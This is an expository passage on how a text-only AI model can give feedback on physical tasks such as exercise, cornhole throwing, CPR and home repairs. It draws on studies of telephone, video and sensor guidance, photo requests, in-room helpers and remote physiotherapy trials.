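The condition has to be something the person can notice. Most people can feel a heel leave the floor, at least if it rises far enough. A condition like "if your back was rounded" is much less useful, because people can't see their own back and may misjudge it by feel. In that case, the assistant should turn the condition into a check, or ask the person to use a camera or have someone watch. One or two conditions are enough, because more would turn the message into a list of everything that can go wrong.

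| The person reports | Feedback the report supports | Feedback it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| "I touched the chair on all ten." | "You went low enough every time. If your heels lifted, stop a little higher next time." | "Perfect squats!" |
| "I touched it on seven." | "Three were too shallow. Were they the last three?" | "Your legs are getting tired." |
| "Done, that felt good." | "How many times did you touch the chair?" | "Great form, keep it up!" |

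There is only poor evidence that people learn better when they expect to do well, though some trainers would use this idea to defend the friendly-sounding praise in the unsupported replies. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2025) re-examined research on raising learners' expectations and on giving them choices, and concluded that the true effects were small and might be zero. They estimated the average statistical power at 6%, which means that a typical experiment had about a 6% chance of detecting the effect, compared with about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect at all.

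Praising form the assistant hasn't seen can also lead people to repeat a mistake. The assistant can still offer encouragement based on what it knows, such as that someone touched the chair on seven squats yesterday and ten today.

### Correcting a throw by text

Suppose someone is practising for cornhole, a garden game in which players toss beanbags underarm at a board with a hole in it. They say that their throws keep missing and ask what they are doing wrong. The assistant could list the common faults, but it has no idea which of them apply. It would do better to ask for measurements:

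> "Put a marker on the grass five metres away and throw ten beanbags at it. Each time, close your eyes as you let go and guess whether it went left, right or straight. Then look, and write down how far left or right of the marker it landed. Don't change your aim until you've thrown all ten, and send me every result, including the bad ones."

The person reports that nine throws landed 60, 10, 80, 0, 50, 70, 20, 40 and 90 cm to the right, and one landed 20 cm to the left. They had guessed "straight" for four of the five that went furthest right.

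The average is 40 cm to the right. The throws scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 35 cm, so the average of ten is uncertain by about 11 cm (35 ÷ √10). A 40 cm error is too large to put down to luck and is worth correcting. The guesses show that the person can't feel which way their throws are going, so the assistant gives them something to look at:

> "Your throws landed 40 cm to the right on average. I can't see your arm, so on the next throw, hold your hand still at the end and look where your fingers point. If they point to the right of the marker, finish each of the next ten throws with your fingers pointing at it. If they already point at the marker, keep the same swing and aim 40 cm further left for the next ten. Where did the ten land?"

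The first sentence gives knowledge of results, and the two conditionals substitute for the knowledge of performance that a coach would get by watching. The second conditional would help even if the assistant never learned why the throws went to the right, because moving the aim corrects a consistent error whatever its cause.

The person replies that their fingers were pointing to the right, and after they changed this, their next ten throws averaged 8 cm to the right. That offset could easily be chance, so the assistant shouldn't suggest another correction. It can say "Your throws are now centred on the marker, so keep doing that." It shouldn't say that their technique is good, because all it knows about the technique is where their fingers pointed.

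The next day, the assistant can test retention by asking for ten more throws before giving any reminder. If the average is still close to the marker, the person has probably learned the correction. If it is back near 40 cm, they were relying on the reminder, and they could practise guessing and measuring for longer before asking for advice. The assistant can't tell from the measurements whether they are straining their shoulder to keep the throws straight, so it should also ask about pain.

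## Bringing in a camera, a sensor or a second person

The assistant can't settle every doubt by asking careful questions. Someone practising for cornhole can measure where each beanbag lands, but may not notice that their shoulder rises as they throw. To find out, the assistant needs a photo, a video, a sensor reading or another person who can look. All of these take time and most involve some loss of privacy, so it matters how much better a remote helper can guide the work when they see it. Some of the best evidence comes from trials in which call-takers guide chest compressions by telephone or video.

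### What a remote helper gains from a picture

In *A randomized controlled simulation trial*, Szöllősi, Horváth and colleagues (2023) asked 147 university students to treat a manikin as if it were a collapsed person. A third had no guidance, a third followed a call-taker's spoken instructions, and a third had a call-taker who could also see them. A member of the research team stood opposite the student and held the phone.

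| | Video | Telephone | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in the right place at the start | 52% | 57% | 71% |
| Hands in the right place at the end | 96% | 57% | 71% |
| Compressions per minute (target 100 to 120) | 101 | 82 | 84 |
| Average depth (target 50 to 60 mm) | 42 mm | 36 mm | 39 mm |
| Time to first compression | 77.5 seconds | 86.1 seconds | 31.3 seconds |
| Everything correct | 10% | 4% | 2% |

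The students on video placed their hands no better than the others at first, but they improved because the call-taker saw the mistake and corrected it. Over the telephone, 43% of students had their hands in the wrong place at both the start and the end. Those call-takers had no way of knowing which students needed correcting.

Seeing the students didn't solve the problem of depth. The three groups did not differ significantly, and all pressed too lightly on average. On a screen, it is easy to see a misplaced hand but hard to judge the difference between 42 and 50 mm. A student told to press harder may also lack the strength or nerve to do so.

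The trial probably overstates the value of video. Only the video call-takers urged students on with words like "faster", so encouragement may explain some of the gain in speed. Sensors in the manikin measured speed and depth, but two paramedics judged hand position from recordings, and trained observers often fail to notice misplaced hands.

An older trial found almost no benefit. Bolle, Scholl and Gilbert (2009), in *Can video mobile phones improve CPR quality when used for dispatcher assistance*, put 180 Norwegian high school students into groups of three, two to treat the manikin and one to handle the phone. According to the manikin's sensors, the typical group had its hands in the right place for 45% of compressions with video and 50% without. Groups with video spent 28 fewer seconds without compressions in a ten-minute session, but only their phones were on loudspeaker, so all three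 students could hear the nurse directly. The picture was often too poor to show details, and the nurses had no training in using video.

Video may still have prevented a more basic mistake. In five of the 60 sessions, the students believed that the manikin was breathing and, with the nurse's help, turned it on its side instead of starting compressions. Four of the five groups had no video. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but video might expose this kind of false report.

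*Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Bielski, Böttiger and colleagues, 2022) combined eight manikin trials, including the Norwegian one. Rescuers averaged 108 compressions a minute with video and 91 without. Neither compression depth nor hand position differed significantly, so the effect on speed is the best supported.

Bielski and colleagues also combined two South Korean studies of real cardiac arrests, in which 22% of patients survived to leave hospital with video guidance and 11% with telephone guidance. Both studies used past records instead of assigning patients to video or telephone at random, so they don't show that video doubled survival. In the video group, 34% of patients had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, compared with 18% in the telephone group, and such patients are much more likely to survive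 anyway. Video guidance also usually requires a second person to hold the phone, and that person can help in other ways.

*Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers' smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres* (Magnusson, Ollis and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the two Korean studies found no association between video and better survival. The review also describes 52 recordings of real resuscitations in Denmark. After video guidance began, hand position was correct or improved in 81% of cases, speed in 78% and depth in 59%. There was no comparison group, but depth again looks hardest to correct from a picture. In a broader Danish study of emergency calls, seeing the patient changed the call-taker's assessment about half the time, more often to "less serious" than to "more serious". A picture can therefore also help an assistant decide whether to hand over.

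Experiments on repairs have had mixed results too. In Kraut, Miller and Siegel's bicycle repairs, adding video to the remote expert's voice didn't make the work better or faster, though it led the experts to offer more help unprompted. In later bicycle experiments by Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, pairs worked faster when the helper stood beside the worker, but a camera on the worker's head made them no faster than talking alone. That camera turns away from the work whenever the worker looks elsewhere. Fussell, Setlock and Kraut later found that a fixed camera showing the whole work area did save time when pairs built a toy robot, so where the camera points may matter as much as having one.

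### Whether an AI model notices the error

The helpers in these studies were people, and an AI model given the same picture may detect less. Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o in Video-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o videos of 110 members of the public doing chest compressions on a manikin. Instructors in the room rated the same people, and sensors in the manikin recorded the actual compressions.

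The last column below gives the factor by which a verdict of "correct" multiplies the odds of an error, calculated as for the shoulder exercise checks. A factor of 1 means the verdict is uninformative.

| What they judged | Judge | Faulty attempts caught | Correct attempts passed | Factor after "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | GPT-4o | 11% | 94% | 0.95 |
| Hand position | Instructors | 26% | 84% | 0.88 |
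| Speed | GPT-4o | 5% | 78% | 1.22 |
| Speed | Instructors | 30% | 83% | 0.85 |
| Depth | GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Depth | Instructors | 48% | 81% | 0.64 |

GPT-4o approved the hand position of 24 of the 27 people who had it wrong, so its approval was almost no evidence that the position was right. It approved the speed of people who were wrong slightly more often than that of people who were right, though that could be chance. It caught most errors of depth, but it also failed more than half of the people who had pressed to the correct depth. It had been told to be strict, which may be part of the reason. The instructors also missed most of the misplaced hands. The hypothetical check used for the shoulder exercise had a factor of 0.22, much better than any of these.

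Park and colleagues explain why GPT-4o did so badly. ChatGPT probably reduces a video to one or two still frames a second, but a rescuer presses up to twice a second, so it would need at least four frames a second to capture the top and bottom of each compression. The picture also contained nothing to show its scale, so the model could not convert movement on the screen into millimetres.

Newer models do only slightly better than guessing. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *X-AQA*, asked several models whether people in exercise videos were using good form, and scored the answers from 0 to 100, giving correct and incorrect form equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored about 57, and random guessing scored 48. Each figure has a margin of about five points either way.

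Telling a model what counts as an error may help, but apparently only if it has been trained to use the criteria. Adding them to the prompt of an untrained open model raised its score by less than one point. Ding and colleagues also trained two versions of that model. The version given criteria in both training and testing scored 56, while the version without them scored 47.

Performance also depends on the type of error. In barbell squats, the trained model scored 81 out of 100 at detecting knees that travelled too far forward, but only 24 at detecting knees that caved inward. An assistant that detects the first error well could easily give someone false confidence about the second.

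Coaching someone live is harder still, because the model also has to decide when to speak. In *GuideMe*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 473 videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. At selected moments, each model received the last minute of video and either commented or stayed silent. The percentages below are calculated from their published results.

| Model | Stayed silent when a comment was needed | Spoke when silence was right |
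|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% |

Gemini 3 Pro missed a needed comment in 22% of the test moments. Liu and colleagues call this the share of needed comments missed, but the total also includes moments when the model should have stayed silent. The models that missed fewer comments mostly did so by talking more, and what they said was often wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 for ordinary instructions but 20 for pointing out errors and 23 for correcting them. In one video, a cook making pizza in a mug reached for the sauce and needed a warning to use marinara, not salsa. GPT-5.2 had a picture, but it just told the cook to add a tablespoon of pizza sauce, much as a text-only assistant would respond to "done".

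A good instructor doesn't comment on every step. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of people guiding others through tasks over video. When the learners had seen the recipe beforehand and could work at their own pace, 12.9% of completed steps required a comment from the instructor. In a second set of recordings, where learners relied on the instructor throughout, 65.9% did. To judge how often to comment, an assistant can ask early on whether the person has done the task before.

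Zhao and colleagues then tested AI models on the same recordings. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 0.06 out of 1 on the recipe tasks for giving the right unprompted help at the right time, and the human instructors scored 0.92. The instructors had an advantage, since their own comments served as the standard. Gemini's score rose to 0.26 when the researchers told it exactly when to speak, and to 0.35 when they also told it what had just happened, so much of the difficulty is in choosing when to speak. When the researchers let another model decide whether to speak, it made about 15 comments a minute, and 62% of them were repeats.

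An assistant with a live camera shouldn't let the person take its silence as approval. It will probably do better to pick a moment in advance and ask one question about what it sees then. It should also keep asking the person about what the camera can't show. *AROMA* (Ning, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant for blind people that combines a chest-mounted phone camera with the cook's own reports, such as that the dough feels sticky. This division of work is sensible, but in a study with eight cooks, only 67% of the assistant's first answers were both relevant and factually correct, and people who can't see the food will find it hard to notice the ones that weren't.

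### Watches and microphones

A smartwatch leaves both hands free and doesn't film anyone's home. *Human-AI collaboration in physical tasks* (Arakawa, 2025) describes PrISM, an assistant that estimates which step someone has reached from a watch's microphone and motion sensor, combined with the usual order and length of the steps. It identifies the current step correctly only about 50% to 60% of the time.

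PrISM handles this by stating its guess in its answer: "If you are washing your hands, then the next step is cutting vegetables." Someone who is rinsing a pan will notice the mistake and can correct it. The same kind of conditional works for feedback on a squat, and a text-only assistant can use it without a watch ("If all eight pegs are in, lay the shelf on top"). The watch's main limitation is that the researchers have to record people doing each new task 10 to 20 times before the system can follow it, so it can't help with an unexpected repair.

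These sensors are best at detecting steps done in the wrong order or at the wrong time. The assistant that Mahfuz and colleagues built for table assembly and soup can alert someone who starts drilling before all the frames are in place, or forgets to stir for two minutes. It cannot detect whether a screw went in straight, and it would struggle to distinguish a radish from a carrot. It might also mistake a turning doorknob for the knob on the stove. Mahfuz and colleagues tested its guidance on computer-generated dialogues, not on people making tables or soup, so its value in a real kitchen is unknown.

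A camera can also play a smaller part. In Zahid, Biswas and colleagues' *ProcAgent* (2026), a small model follows furniture assembly continuously, and a larger one examines the picture only to resolve a specific doubt. If the picture conflicts with the expected order of steps, the assistant asks the person about it before correcting them. For example, it may ask whether the legs are secure before the person lifts the table. The ten people who tried it liked that all the processing happens on a device in the home. An answer that depends on the picture takes about eight seconds, which is fast enough for assembling a table but too slow to interrupt a hand movement in progress.

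Zahid and colleagues argue that a needless interruption often does more harm than a missed error, because annoyed people stop using the assistant. This is reasonable for a table leg, but for a bicycle brake or a child's car seat, catching a fault is worth a few unnecessary questions.

### Asking for a photo

The simplest way to get outside observation is to ask for a photo. Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, but it follows from the problems reported in the studies above.

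Before asking for a photo, the assistant should decide which error the photo needs to rule out. If the error would show where a bike's axle meets the fork, the assistant should ask for a close-up of that spot. A request for "a photo of the bike" will probably produce a picture of the whole bicycle, in which the end of the axle is a few dark pixels, too small to judge.

Next, the assistant should choose when the person takes the photo. The best time is usually just before a step that would hide the work or make it hard to undo, such as fitting a faceplate over wires. For a movement, it is when the error would show. Heels tend to lift near the bottom of a squat, so a photo of someone standing up straight afterwards won't show whether they lifted. The person can film a few squats and send a still from the lowest point, which also avoids relying on the software to choose the right frame.

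The camera should point at right angles to the direction of the error. A view from the side shows how deep a squat is and whether the heels lift, while a view from the front shows whether the knees cave in. A fence post that looks upright from the front may be leaning straight towards the camera, so checking it takes one photo from the front and one from the side. Holding the camera level with the subject also helps, because heights are hard to judge from above.

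If size matters, the picture needs an object of known size, such as a ruler or a coin, at the same distance from the camera as the work, since nearer objects look bigger. A door frame or a spirit level is more useful for judging slopes. Left and right can also be confused, particularly because some phones mirror pictures from the front camera. A piece of tape on the person's right shoe shows which side is which.

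| Doubt | Photo to ask for | What it still doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bicycle axle fully seated? | A close-up of each end of the axle, from the side | Whether the lever is tight |
| Do the heels lift in a squat? | The lowest point, from the side, with the phone propped near the floor | Pain, or the heel hidden behind the other foot |
| Is each wire in the right terminal? | The terminals from straight ahead, before the faceplate goes on, with the power off and tested | Whether the wires are still dead, or firmly held |
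| Does the child's car seat move too far? | Two photos from the same spot with a ruler in view, one with the seat pushed each way | How hard the parent pushed, or whether the harness is loose |

A request for the squat might look like this:

> "Prop your phone near the floor, two metres to your left, so I can see your whole body from the side. Film three squats, then send me a still from the lowest point of the last one. I'll only check whether your left heel is on the floor."

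When the photo arrives, the assistant should describe what it sees before giving a verdict: "There seems to be a gap under your left heel. Could that be a shadow?" The person can then correct a misreading, as they can with PrISM's guesses. If the photo is too dark or something blocks the view, the assistant should say so and ask for another. If the second photo is no better, a check is likely to be quicker than a third.

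Even a clear photo shouldn't be enough to approve a risky step. The CPR results show that a model may approve almost everything, so "I can't see a problem" is weak evidence that there isn't one. A model that is too strict will raise false alarms, so an apparent fault is a reason to check the work before taking it apart. If the photo and the person's report disagree, a check should settle which is right.

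A photo of the work can't replace a check of something like voltage or tightness, but the assistant can often ask for a photo of the check itself, which is easier to interpret. For example, a photo of a spirit level on a shelf, with the bubble in view, shows a slope that the assistant might not detect if it saw only the shelf.

A photo of a socket reveals little about a person, but a photo of someone exercising may show their body, their home and other people. The assistant should ask for a picture that shows only what it needs to answer the question, and suggest keeping faces, letters and screens out of it. Park and colleagues left faces out of their CPR videos, and GPT-4o's assessments still closely matched the instructors' on steps such as calling for help. Anyone else in the picture should agree to it first. If the person would rather not send a picture, the assistant should offer a check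 that doesn't need one or suggest asking someone to help. It shouldn't promise that a photo will stay private unless it knows how the company stores and uses it.

### Asking someone in the room

A second person can move around for a better view, touch the work and test how firmly it holds. They can also see what the person doing the task can't, such as that person's own back. But the instructors in the CPR study missed about three quarters of the misplaced hands even though they were in the room, and an untrained friend is unlikely to do better if asked only "Does this look right?" Friends also tend to be polite, so they may not point out a mistake.

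The assistant should give the helper one thing to watch, a place to stand and something to count. For the shoulder exercise, it could write:

> "Could you ask someone to stand on your right, watch only your elbow, and type how many times in ten turns it moves away from your ribs?"

The helper should answer before hearing what the person thinks. If the assistant knows a helper is available, it can also ask the helper to repeat a check from the beginning. A friend who pushes the car seat without having watched the parent do it provides a nearly independent second result, while one who only watches the parent push it and agrees that it seems firm adds very little.

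Some tasks need a helper who knows what good work looks like. An untrained friend can count how often an elbow moves but can't tell whether an electrician would accept the wiring. When a check needs that kind of expertise, bringing in a second person means handing the task over to someone qualified.

### When to go without

Asking for a picture makes sense when the work can safely wait and the picture could change the next instruction. A bicycle repair can pause while the owner takes a photo. Someone on a ladder or holding up a heavy cupboard shouldn't reach for a phone, and someone pressing on a wound would have to take a hand away. In those cases, the assistant should ask for a picture only if somebody else is free to take it.

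During a cardiac arrest, a lone rescuer should never stop to set up a camera. At 100 compressions a minute, stopping for 20 seconds to prop up the phone means missing about 33 compressions. The video groups in the trials didn't miss compressions this way because someone else held the phone. In the 2023 trial, the first compression came nine seconds sooner with video than by telephone.

The video may also fail to connect. In two simulations that Magnusson and colleagues describe, 15% of attempted video calls failed because of software problems, and 24% failed because the caller didn't pick up. In another simulation, people with video guidance used a defibrillator more correctly but took longer to deliver the shock. Some rescuers also felt that the video drew their attention away from the patient.

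Guidance also takes time. The students without guidance started compressions after 31 seconds, about 46 seconds sooner than those on video. Most of them had first-aid training, so this doesn't mean that people in general are better off without help, but an assistant shouldn't delay someone who already knows what to do.

If two people are present, one should start compressions while the other calls the emergency number, puts the phone on loudspeaker and turns on the camera if the call-taker asks for it. A lone rescuer should put the phone on the floor beside them with the loudspeaker on, and need not turn on the camera until somebody else arrives.

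## Exercise and rehabilitation at a distance

Physiotherapists often teach an exercise once, send the patient home to practise, and check their technique a few weeks later. In between, like a text-only assistant, they can't see how the patient does the exercise. In *The majority are not performing home-exercises correctly*, Faber, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested how well people retain an exercise after a single lesson. They taught 29 physiotherapy students to raise one arm sideways to shoulder height against an elastic band. The lesson took 7 to 10 minutes and included a demonstration, a metronome for timing, and corrections until the student did the exercise properly.

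The students practised at home for two weeks, then came back and did the exercise without the metronome or any comments. Thirteen had correct form, 14 kept the band under load for the right length of time, and only 7 managed both.

Each repetition should have taken eight seconds under load: three to raise the arm, two to hold it and three to lower it. Three sets of ten should then take 240 seconds. A sensor on the band showed an average of about 253 seconds, hardly changed since the lesson, although Faber and colleagues had expected the students to rush. Individual totals ranged from 160 to 370 seconds, so a repetition lasted about five seconds for the fastest student and twelve for the slowest.

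Correct form was a poor predictor of correct timing. Of the 29 students, 7 got both right, and about 6 would have done so if the two were unrelated. An assistant therefore has to check form and timing separately.

### Small errors add up

Faber and colleagues counted form as correct only if the student got all seven elements right.

| Element | Students who got it right |
|---|---|
| Body upright | 29 of 29 |
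| Palm facing the floor | 28 of 29 |
| Band already taut with the arm down | 28 of 29 |
| Feet hip-width apart | 26 of 29 |
| Arm slightly forward of straight out to the side | 25 of 29 |
| Arm raised to shoulder height and no higher | 24 of 29 |
| Elbow slightly bent | 20 of 29 |

Even the hardest element was right for 69% of students. But if the errors were independent, the share who got everything right would be the product of all seven:

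29/29 × 28/29 × 28/29 × 26/29 × 25/29 × 24/29 × 20/29 ≈ 41%

This is close to the 45% that Faber and colleagues observed. The 16 students with incorrect form made 23 errors between them, so at least nine made only one. The same calculation would give 60% if everyone had kept the elbow bent, and 84% if the height and direction of the arm had also been right. An assistant could therefore prevent most of the faulty performances by checking these three elements.

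The 55% error rate used earlier to show the value of checking comes from this experiment. The rate may be higher among patients, because these students were young, free of pain and training to teach exercises themselves. On the other hand, the physiotherapist who judged their form knew they were back for the follow-up, which may have influenced her.

The choice of exercise also matters. In *Quality of knee strengthening exercises performed at home deteriorates after one week* (2022), Mitchell, Lee and colleagues taught leg exercises to 19 healthy adults (average age 63) and gave them a leaflet with pictures. Motion-capture cameras recorded the exercises after the lesson and again a week later. In the simplest exercise, which involved lying on the back and sliding a heel towards the buttocks, people bent the knee just as far the second time.

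The hardest exercise was to raise a straight leg along one side of an imaginary V with the hip turned inwards, then along the other side with the hip turned outwards. After a week, the average hip angle had changed by about 30 degrees in each part. In the first part, it went from 12 degrees inwards to 16 degrees outwards, a serious mistake because the direction determines which muscles the exercise trains. The angles varied so much that a 30-degree change in any one person could have been ordinary variation, but the change in the group's average was too large to attribute to chance.

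A text-only assistant should therefore prefer exercises like the heel slide, which move in one direction and have an obvious end point. It can also repeat the instructions at every session. In *Mobile Phone–Supported Physiotherapy for Frozen Shoulder* (Stütz, Emsenhuber and colleagues, 2017), five patients followed an app in which an animated figure demonstrated four exercises. After up to three weeks, they did the exercises almost perfectly. But a physiotherapist had taught them the exercises first, most were already having physiotherapy, and there was no comparison group.

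### What counts as good enough

In most trials, rehabilitation delivered by telephone, app or video (telerehabilitation) works about as well as treatment in person, even though so many people exercise incorrectly at home. *Delivery of Allied Health Interventions Using Telehealth Modalities* (Raymond, Christie and colleagues, 2024) combined seven physiotherapy trials with 450 people in total and found a difference in pain between the two of about 1 mm on a 100 mm scale.

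A trial that finds no significant difference between two treatments hasn't necessarily shown that they are equally good, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference. Researchers who want to show that a remote treatment is good enough can run a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance on a margin, which is how much worse the remote treatment could be before the difference would matter to patients. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the results reasonably well. If the worst end of that range is within the margin, they call the treatment non-inferior.

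*Effectiveness of real‐time visual supervised telerehabilitation on functioning following knee arthroplasty* (De Sire, Prestifilippo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind by Russell and colleagues (2011). Sixty-five Australians recovering from a knee replacement had one session a week for six weeks, either in person or over a very slow video link. The margin was 1.3 points on a questionnaire about the knee. The in-person group improved by 2.16 points and the video group by 3.26.

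De Sire and colleagues count the trial as support for telerehabilitation, although they report that the confidence limit for the difference was 2.07 points, which exceeded the margin. The video group did 1.10 points better, so 2.07 is probably the most by which video could plausibly have been better, which would not count against it. That limit is 0.97 above the observed difference, so the other end of the range should be about 0.97 below it, which would leave video still ahead by 0.13. If 2.07 had been the amount by which video could be worse, the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

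A larger Canadian trial by Moffet and colleagues, also described by de Sire and colleagues, is easier to interpret. It compared live video with home visits after knee replacement, and its confidence intervals stayed within the limits.

### What the therapist could observe

The trials with live video are less useful for a text-only assistant because the remote therapists could see their patients. *Telerehabilitation consultations with a physiotherapist for chronic knee pain versus in-person consultations* (2024) reports the PEAK trial, in which 394 Australians had five consultations over three months. Pain fell by 3.0 points out of 10 with in-person care and 3.1 with video, and video was non-inferior to in-person care for both pain and function.

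In *Internet-Based Telerehabilitation Versus in-Person Therapeutic Exercises in Young Adult Females* (Nilmart, Sichuai and colleagues, 2025), fifty young women with neck pain exercised three times a week for six weeks, with every session supervised. Physiotherapists corrected half of them by voice over Zoom, and the other half by voice and by hand in a laboratory. The groups did not differ significantly, but the trial had no non-inferiority margin, so this does not establish that video works as well. Head posture improved by 8.8 degrees in person and 6.9 over video. With 25 people in each group, that difference could be chance or a real benefit of hands-on correction.

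Telerehabilitation often doesn't include live supervision. Of the 26 physiotherapy trials that Raymond and colleagues found, only eight used live remote supervision. In 14, people exercised alone and a therapist followed up later, and one trial combined the two methods.

Apps and sensors can give the therapist a record to review, and some also coach the patient automatically. *Digital Telerehabilitation After Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Reddy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of such programmes after knee replacement. In VERITAS, one of the largest, a simulated trainer demonstrated the exercises and tracked the patient's movements. After 12 weeks, the programme was non-inferior to ordinary physiotherapy on a knee questionnaire, and more of its patients completed all their exercises.

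This trial is the closest of these to an AI coach, but it's still very different from a chat assistant. Reddy and colleagues sort the programmes by whether they rely mainly on wearable sensors, live feedback on movement, monitoring by a clinician, or a mixture that includes contact with a therapist. None of these categories describes a chatbot working only from what patients type. The technology can also be a burden. In one study, 60% of the patients who completed the programme needed a caregiver's help to use the trackers or the app.

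Physiotherapy by telephone is the closest parallel to guidance from a text-only assistant. *Effectiveness of PhysioDirect telephone assessment and advice services* (Salisbury, Montgomery and colleagues, 2013) studied 2,249 patients in England who either waited for a face-to-face appointment or could telephone a senior physiotherapist first. The physiotherapists worked through computerised questions and had been trained to picture a patient's difficulties from the conversation. After the call, they usually sent written exercises and asked the patient to call again in two to four weeks.

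Telephone patients typically got help after 7 days, while the other patients waited 34. Six months later, the two groups' physical health was almost identical, with a difference of 0.01 points and a confidence interval from 0.80 worse to 0.79 better. That interval is within the margin of two points in either direction that Salisbury and colleagues had set. However, the telephone patients were slightly less satisfied overall.

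In the PhysioDirect trial, physiotherapists first assessed 1,237 patients by telephone, and 586 of them (47%) never needed a face-to-face appointment. The trial's good results include the patients who did need one, so they don't show how well telephone treatment works alone. They support starting with a conversation and bringing in someone who can see the patient when the conversation isn't enough.

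Smaller trials tested exercise programmes delivered mainly by telephone. Odole and Ojo (2014), in *Is Telephysiotherapy an Option for Improved Quality of Life*, divided 50 Nigerians with knee arthritis into two groups. One exercised in a clinic three times a week for six weeks, and the other did the exercises at home while a physiotherapist monitored its members by telephone. Both groups reported better physical and psychological health. The home group received a lot of attention, with three calls a week according to *Effectiveness of telephone-based interventions for managing osteoarthritis and spinal pain*.

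*Virtual Tools to Enable Management of Knee Osteoarthritis* cites other trials in which telephone programmes worked as well as in-person ones. It also cites two in which people who got exercise advice by telephone did better than people who got only information, though the benefit later faded.

### Who had already examined the patient, and who looked for harm

Nearly everyone in these trials had seen a professional before the remote treatment began. General practitioners had referred 98% of the PhysioDirect patients. Odole and Ojo recruited theirs from a physiotherapy clinic, and the knee-replacement patients had all seen a surgeon. Raymond and colleagues reviewed 52 trials, including some of speech therapy and psychology. Three of the 52 began with face-to-face sessions, and four more included one to three such sessions for at least some patients.

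Someone who asks a chat assistant about a sore shoulder may not have seen a clinician. If the cause is a fracture or a torn tendon, an exercise could be the wrong treatment even if it is performed perfectly. The trials provide no evidence that an assistant could detect either injury from a description.

How much harm researchers find depends heavily on how they look for it. In PEAK, 21% of the in-person group and 19% of the video group reported an adverse event, and none of the events were serious. In their study of telephone advice, Salisbury and colleagues asked doctors and physiotherapists to report suspected harms, read every patient's general-practice notes, and found none in either group. Telephone advice seems unlikely to have been so much safer than video. People probably don't call their doctor about a sore knee after exercise, but will mention it if a researcher asks.

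Even if records are complete and nobody in a group of *n* people is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 586 patients treated entirely by telephone, that is about 1 in 200. Raymond and colleagues combined four physiotherapy trials and found almost the same rate of adverse events with telehealth as in person, but the confidence interval ran from about a third of the in-person rate to nearly three times that rate.

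### Why poor form and good results can coexist

The trials conflict with Faber and colleagues' experiment less than they seem to. Even the in-person patients saw a physiotherapist only five times in three months in PEAK, and about three times in six months in the PhysioDirect trial. Someone who exercises three times a week does about 39 sessions in three months, so a therapist who meets them five times will miss most of those sessions, whether they meet in a clinic or on a screen. Both groups could therefore have made the same mistakes and recovered equally well. This doesn't explain trials like Odole and Ojo's, in which a physiotherapist led the clinic group's exercises three times a week.

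For many conditions, the amount of exercise may also matter more than its exact form. Suppose a straight elbow reduces the benefit of each session by a tenth. Someone who does every session with a straight elbow gets 90% of the possible benefit, while someone with perfect form who skips half the sessions gets 50%. Skipping is common. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which over half of patients only partly followed their home programme and over 15% didn't follow it at all.

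Remote contact may help by encouraging people to keep up their exercises. *Effects of Exercise-Based Telerehabilitation for Knee Osteoarthritis* describes a 2024 trial by Tümtürk and colleagues in which 57 people with knee arthritis received the same exercises over WhatsApp or on paper. The WhatsApp group followed the programme more closely, and their pain and function improved more.

Reddy and colleagues describe a trial that comes close to testing whether form matters. Patients with diabetes who had just had a knee replacement followed the same remote programme with or without feedback from motion sensors. Those with the sensors became stronger, did better at standing up from a chair, and improved more on parts of a knee questionnaire. Form may therefore matter more than the other trials suggest, although people may also work harder when a device is measuring them. A trial would have to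 record form, amount of exercise and recovery in the same patients to separate these explanations.

Doing more of an exercise can't make up for an error that changes what the exercise does. Someone who turns the hip the wrong way in the V exercise every day for a month has mostly trained the wrong muscles.

### Where form matters more

The benefit of exercise depends on the average repetition, but a single bad one can cause an injury. Thirty repetitions three times a week for 12 weeks is 1,080 repetitions. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. With a light elastic band, that repetition would probably just be wasted, but with a heavy barbell the person could hurt their back or get trapped under the bar. An assistant guiding a beginner by text should keep to weights the person could put down safely at any point, and leave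 heavy lifts to a coach who can watch.

**Recent surgery** needs more care. Remote treatment after knee replacement has gone well, but those patients followed programmes designed for their operation, and clinicians could change the programmes. An assistant should ask what limits the surgeon or physiotherapist set and stay within them. If the person doesn't know, they should find out before starting. One patient in the studies Reddy and colleagues reviewed had pain and swelling from overdoing a sensor-guided programme, even with remote monitoring.

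**A risk of falling** is another reason to have someone in the room. VERITAS recorded more falls with the simulated trainer than with ordinary physiotherapy, and could not show that the trainer was non-inferior on falls. De Sire and colleagues list poor balance, serious problems with thinking or the senses, and unstable medical conditions among the usual reasons not to treat someone remotely. An assistant can offer a person with poor balance exercises in a sturdy chair, but should leave standing balance exercises to someone who is there to catch the person.

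In-person care has also done better for some problems. Raymond and colleagues describe a trial with burns patients in which everyone treated in person had regained full movement after three months, compared with 70% of those treated remotely. A therapist may need to stretch scarred skin by hand, or see how far the person is stretching it. *Telerehabilitation as a Therapeutic Exercise Tool versus Face-to-Face Physiotherapy* (Muñoz-Tomás, Burillo-Lafuente and colleagues, 2023) found similar results overall in 11 trials, but one trial reported that people with multiple sclerosis managed their fatigue better after conventional rehabilitation.

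### A session by text

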